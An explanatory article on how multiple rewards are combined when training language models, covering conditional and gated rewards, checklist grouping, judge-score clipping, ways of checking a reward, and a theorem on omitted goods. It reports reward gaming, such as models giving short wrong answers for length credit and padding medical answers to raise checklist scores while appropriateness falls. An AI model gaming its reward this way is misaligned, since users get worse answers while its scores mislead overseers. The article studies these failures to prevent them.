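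A conditional reward can enforce a priority between two scores. Under the general rule in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the easier score counts only if the harder one reaches a threshold.

A veto goes further and cancels the whole reward. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the checklist score by zero if an answer breaks any of its rules against gaming the reward. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, cancels the credit for both the final answer and the checklist when the judge confirms a listed mistake. Like a threshold rule, either veto gives no partial credit to an answer that nearly passes.

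Designers can also enforce floors as constraints. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues for hard limits on safety, legality and privacy, because a high score on one objective can hide a serious violation of another in a weighted sum. It is a position paper that relies on argument and a small diagnostic test rather than a training comparison. A floor on correctness has to apply to each answer and not just to the average, or the model can meet it by answering easy questions correctly and give short wrong answers to the rest.

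#### Log-sigmoid transforms

An older proposal keeps the sum but changes what it adds. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call an answer "good" on some property if a person would prefer it to a reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is $\sigma(r-r^{\text{ref}})$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, $r^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer's, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The combined reward adds up the logarithms of these probabilities:

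$$\sum_i\log\sigma(r_i-r_i^{\text{ref}})=\log\prod_i\sigma(r_i-r_i^{\text{ref}}).$$

If the judgements on different properties are independent for a given prompt and answer, the product is the probability that the answer is good on all of them.

In the paper's example, one answer has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, while another has a 45% chance on the first and a 99% chance on the second. The raw Bradley-Terry rewards add up to 4.39 for both answers. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so the transformed reward is higher for the balanced answer.

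Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate the probability of "all of these" from separate probabilities without an assumption such as independence.

The transformed reward is still additive, because each logarithm depends on only one property. Each term levels off as its score improves, which encourages balance, but brevity adds as much to the reward for a wrong answer as for a correct one.

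Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless. They compared the transformed sum with the best of several weighted sums of the raw rewards, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9. An answer counted as a win if it beat the original model's median score on both helpfulness and harmlessness, as scored by a larger reward model not used in training. Training on the transformed sum produced more winning answers, however far it moved the model from the original.

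This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the combination rule, because the transform also helped when Wang and colleagues trained on helpfulness or harmlessness alone. The transform keeps training from pushing up the scores of answers that are already good. They point out that the combined reward also did better after very little training, when there was hardly any of this to prevent. That supports their view that balancing helpfulness and harmlessness contributed, although they didn't test whether another transform that levels off would have worked as well.

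### Conditional rewards in mathematics

Liu and colleagues provide a more direct test. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems for 500 steps, with one reward for answering correctly and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. They tried giving the length reward to every answer within the limit, and also tried giving it only to those that were correct.

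They also varied the training algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training encourages each answer. In a group of two, rewards of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, and so do rewards of 0 and 2. GRPO therefore encourages a correct short answer no more strongly than a correct long one when the other answer in the group is wrong.

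Their algorithm, GDPO, calculates a separate advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages. The answer that earns both rewards gets an advantage of 1.41 instead of 0.71. This preserves more information, but it is still a sum, so any interaction between the rewards has to come from the conditional length reward.

The table gives results on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
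|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length always paid | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length paid only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length always paid | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length paid only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Within each algorithm, only the length reward changes, so these comparisons nearly isolate the effect of the combination rule. However, the conditional version also gives less length reward in total, so Liu and colleagues tested smaller weights on the ordinary length reward. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit.

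The gain in accuracy is less certain. Each result averages 16 attempts, but the competition has only 30 questions, so 4.6 percentage points amounts to between one and two questions. On four other mathematics benchmarks, the conditional reward changed GDPO's accuracy by between −0.4 and 1.9 points. GRPO's accuracy stayed the same on one of these and fell by about a point on the other three. The conditional reward reliably stopped the model from shortening its answers too readily to earn the length reward, but whether the model became more accurate depended on the algorithm.

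### Combining the items on a checklist

A medical checklist may have thirty scores to add up, many more than just correctness and brevity. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests what happens when a model trains on such a sum. It measures *coverage*, the score on a medical benchmark's detailed checklists, which resemble those used in training. It also measures *appropriateness*, the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that training never used. One example is whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in the text.

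The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps under each reward, with three random seeds.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same items in groups, each of which must hold completely | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |
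| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |

Training on the sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. The model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Shortening the answers or changing the weights hardly helped. Grouping the same items recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness.

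Grouping items changes which improvements raise the reward most. Suppose a group has three items, each with weight 1/3. The model satisfies two easy items with probability 0.9 each and the key medical decision with probability 0.1, all independently. Under the sum, raising any of these probabilities by 0.1 adds 0.033 to the average reward. If the group is rewarded only when all three items hold, raising the key decision from 0.1 to 0.2 adds $0.1\times0.9\times0.9=0.081$, while raising an easy item from 0.9 to 1 adds only $0.1\times0.9\times0.1=0.009$. Improving an item adds more reward when the rest of its group is likely to hold, which makes the items complements.

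This is the best-controlled of the checklist comparisons, because the item wording, prompts and optimiser stay the same. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of the arithmetic, since the judge also evaluates the items differently when it returns one verdict per group instead of one per item. Partial credit for groups worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, and the researchers don't claim that a strict "all of these" rule is best.

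None of the trained models in the table was as appropriate as the untrained one. Training the model to imitate example answers, with no reward, scored 66.3, higher than any of those trained models. Training on the sum lowered appropriateness in medicine, science and dialogue but raised it by 16 points in writing. In science, regrouping the original items recovered at most 3.2 points, while regrouping and rewriting them recovered 7.5.

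#### Softer dependencies

Some items depend on others without forming a group in which everything must hold. Good use of evidence, for example, deserves less credit if the facts are wrong. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, draw a diagram of these dependencies for each checklist. Their method, GEAR, reduces an item's score when the items it depends on seem to fail. If an item has score $p$ and depends on one other item with score $q$, its adjusted score is

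$$p\,[q+(1-q)\lambda].$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of credit that the item keeps when the other item fails. If the use of evidence scores 0.9 and the facts score 0.1, a sum counts the full 0.9 for evidence, while GEAR with $\lambda=0.2$ counts $0.9\times0.28\approx0.25$. With $\lambda=0$ and scores of exactly 0 or 1, GEAR becomes the conditional reward for brevity.

Lv and colleagues compared this with a plain sum and with *hard gating*, which removes all of an item's credit when an item it depends on fails. Every method used the same policy model, data, checklists and training budget. The scores are averages over medical, writing and legal benchmarks, with three training runs each.

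| Model | Sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

Connecting the items at random did slightly worse than the sum on the medical benchmark, so GEAR's gain came from the right dependencies and not just from lower scores. Writing the same dependencies into the text of each item and then adding the scores raised Qwen's average to 69.9, a gain about half as large as GEAR's. In a blind comparison, people preferred GEAR's answers to the sum's in 73% of pairs, excluding ties.

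Hard gating did worse than the sum here, but in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, groups that had to hold completely did better than the sum. One reason may be that hard gating relies on a separate verdict for each item, so one mistaken verdict can cancel credit for several others. Lv and colleagues also suggest this. On human-labelled cases, hard gating kept only 23% of the credit that should have counted, compared with 65% for GEAR. A judge that reads a whole group at once makes one decision, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake that affects several items.

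The two experiments also measure different things. Lv and colleagues use benchmarks that are largely checklists. Coverage rose under every reward in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, so a rise in such scores doesn't rule out a fall in appropriateness.

#### Scales hidden in the judge's scores

Equally weighted checklist items may still count unequally. A judge that is confident about brevity might give scores of −10 and 10 for it, but only −2 and 2 for a subtle point about correctness, so brevity would count five times as much.

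In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this imbalance by rescaling each item so that meeting it added one point on average. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer groups ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset. The rescaling also magnified the judge's errors on items that were hard for it to judge.

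Clipping worked better. For each prompt, the method finds a typical low score and a typical high score, then replaces any score outside that range with the nearer limit. This raised the share to 77.2%. Using a stronger judge with the raw scores raised it more, to 84.9%.

They then trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks with each reward, changing only how they transformed the scores. On a separate writing benchmark, the model scored 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training on raw scores and 52.2 after training on clipped scores.

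These experiments isolate the transformation well, but they don't test complements, because the correct ranking depends only on how many items each answer meets. They do give a designer a reason to check the scales of the rewards before concluding that adding them is the problem.

### Checking a finished reward

Whichever rule the designer picks, the same three kinds of check apply, and two of them need no training.

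#### Removing one good

The designer can check the reward by changing one property that matters in an answer and seeing how the reward changes. If a correct short answer becomes wrong but stays the same length, the conditional reward falls from 2 to 0, while the sum falls only from 2 to 1. If a wrong long answer becomes short but stays wrong, the conditional reward stays at 0, while the sum rises from 0 to 1. The check should use answers that nobody used to design or fit the reward.

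*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar test on the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. The table shows how much each edit changed three of the rewards. A paraphrase raised each reward by about 1 point, so smaller changes mean little.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same items in groups | Rewritten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
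| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

The summed reward rises a lot when an answer mentions more things and barely falls when the key advice is deleted, so the test predicted the failure before any training. Grouping alone didn't penalise the deletion either, probably because many groups in the untrained model's answers had already failed and had no reward left to lose. The designer should therefore run the test on answers that satisfy everything as well as on ordinary ones.

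#### Comparing lotteries

Suppose one batch contains 50 correct short answers and 50 wrong long ones, and another contains 50 correct long answers and 50 wrong short ones. Adding one point for each correct answer and one for each short answer gives both batches 100. The conditional reward, which counts brevity only in correct answers, gives the first batch 100 and the second 50. The designer can ask users which batch they prefer and compare their choice with these totals.

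The check should also cover what the training algorithm does to the reward. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can erase the difference between rewards of 1 and 2, so a reward that passes the lottery test may still fail to guide training.

#### Optimising hard and reading the results

Some flaws appear only when a model searches for high scores. The designer can start with *best-of-k* sampling, which takes little compute, by generating $k$ answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. Wang and colleagues used values of $k$ up to 191. They plotted helpfulness against harmlessness for the selected answers and found that the weighted sum often chose answers that were much better on one than on the other.

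The next step is a short training run that saves the model at regular intervals. In a repeat of the medical experiment, training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps. With the rewritten groups, appropriateness was still 50.3 after 50 steps but fell to 35.3 by the end of the run. A designer who stopped checking after 50 steps would have caught the drop under the weighted sum but missed most of the drop under the rewritten groups.

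The final evaluation should use more than one judge, and none of them should see the checklist. When judging medical answers without a checklist, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the model trained on the sum in 66% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. For science answers, the figures were 1% and 90%. When judges disagree this much, someone who knows the subject has to read the answers.

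### When the reward omits a good

Strong optimisation is especially harmful if the reward leaves out a good that complements the others. Suppose an agent divides 12 units of effort among three goods, putting $x$, $y$ and $z$ units into each, and the true value is the product $xyz$. The best division is 4 units each, which gives 64. If the designer leaves out the third good and rewards $xy$, the agent chooses 6, 6 and 0, and the true value is 0.

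The table follows an agent that starts with most of its effort on the third good and gradually moves it to the other two.

| Division of effort | Reward $xy$ | True value $xyz$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 3, 3, 6 | 9 | 54 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 36 | 0 |

At first, the reward and the true value rise together, so the early results look good. Later, the true value starts to fall while the reward keeps rising.

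Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). Their theorem has these conditions:

- More of any good always increases the person's utility.
- The reward depends on only some of the goods, and increases with each of those.
- All the goods draw on the same limited resources, and each has a lowest possible level.
- The agent keeps improving the reward until it settles on one outcome.

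Every omitted good then ends at its lowest level. If an omitted good were above that level, the agent could give up a little of it, use the freed resources for a good that the reward includes, and increase the reward.

The theorem doesn't require the goods to be complements, but how much the person loses depends on whether they are. In each row below, the agent starts with the division that maximizes the true value. The designer then drops the third good from the formula.

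| True value | Best possible | After omitting the third good | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x+y+z$ | 12 | 12 | none |
| $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}+\sqrt{z}$ | 6 | 4.9 | 18% |
| $xyz$ | 64 | 0 | 100% |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the person's utility becomes arbitrarily low. These conditions can't hold in the shoe or product examples, where the worst possible value is 0. If a good doesn't compete with the others for resources, omitting it may do no harm.

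Changing how rewards are combined can't make up for a good that the rewards leave out, as Lv and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. The medical checklists had this problem in addition to the problem with summing, since no item addressed obscuring the decision with unrequested advice. The failure conditions in the rewritten groups added such items, and removing these conditions lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points.

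A designer can also look for missing criteria while the model is training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares pairs of answers and adds a criterion when the comparison shows something missing from the checklist. This improved results by up to 8 percentage points over training on fixed, human-written checklists. The gain comes from new criteria, so it isn't evidence for or against any way of combining them.

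### Noise under minimum rules

These results may tempt a designer to replace every sum with a minimum, so that no item can make up for another. But a minimum picks out whichever score has the most negative error. Suppose an answer deserves 0 on two items, and the judge's errors $X$ and $Y$ are independent with a standard normal distribution. The lower score can be written as

$$\min(X,Y)=\frac{X+Y}{2}-\frac{|X-Y|}{2}.$$

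The first part averages 0 and the second averages $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, so the minimum averages about −0.56, although the answer's true score is 0. With ten items, the minimum averages about −1.54. The mean of the ten scores does not have this bias.

The bias can change how answers rank because it lowers rewards most for answers that are equally good at everything. For example, suppose one answer deserves 0 on all ten items, and another deserves −1.5 on one item and 5 on the other nine. The second answer's lowest score almost always comes from its one bad item, so its noisy minimum averages −1.50, while the first answer's averages −1.54. The answer with the serious flaw therefore gets a slightly higher reward on average.

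Yes-or-no items have a similar problem. If a judge recognises each satisfied item 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, an answer that satisfies all ten items passes an all-or-nothing check only about 60% of the time. A sum would still give it 9.5 points out of 10 on average. All-or-nothing rewards also give every answer the same score in many groups, which provides no training signal for GRPO. In the medical experiment, this happened in about two thirds of groups when the whole checklist was scored as all-or-nothing.

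The designer can reduce the noise by scoring each item several times and averaging the scores before taking the minimum. Four independent scores halve the error, so the bias for ten items falls from −1.54 to −0.77. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the judge repeats. Small groups, or letting items keep some credit as GEAR does, also limit the damage from a single error.

### Language models that stop balancing

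A language model may fail to balance its objectives even when the instructions describe them correctly. In 2025, Pihlakas and co-authors gave existing language models text-only versions of tasks like his grid worlds. The models often balanced the objectives at first, but later in the same run they drifted into maximising one, sometimes far past its target, and neglecting the others.

The researchers didn't train the models on the tasks' rewards, so the results don't compare combination rules. Like the grid worlds, the tasks test balance more than complementarity. But a designer who wants a model to keep supplying complementary goods can't judge it by its first few choices. The test has to run for as long as the model will work without supervision, and the designer should score the last part of each run separately, because a model that stopped balancing halfway through can still have a good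 average.
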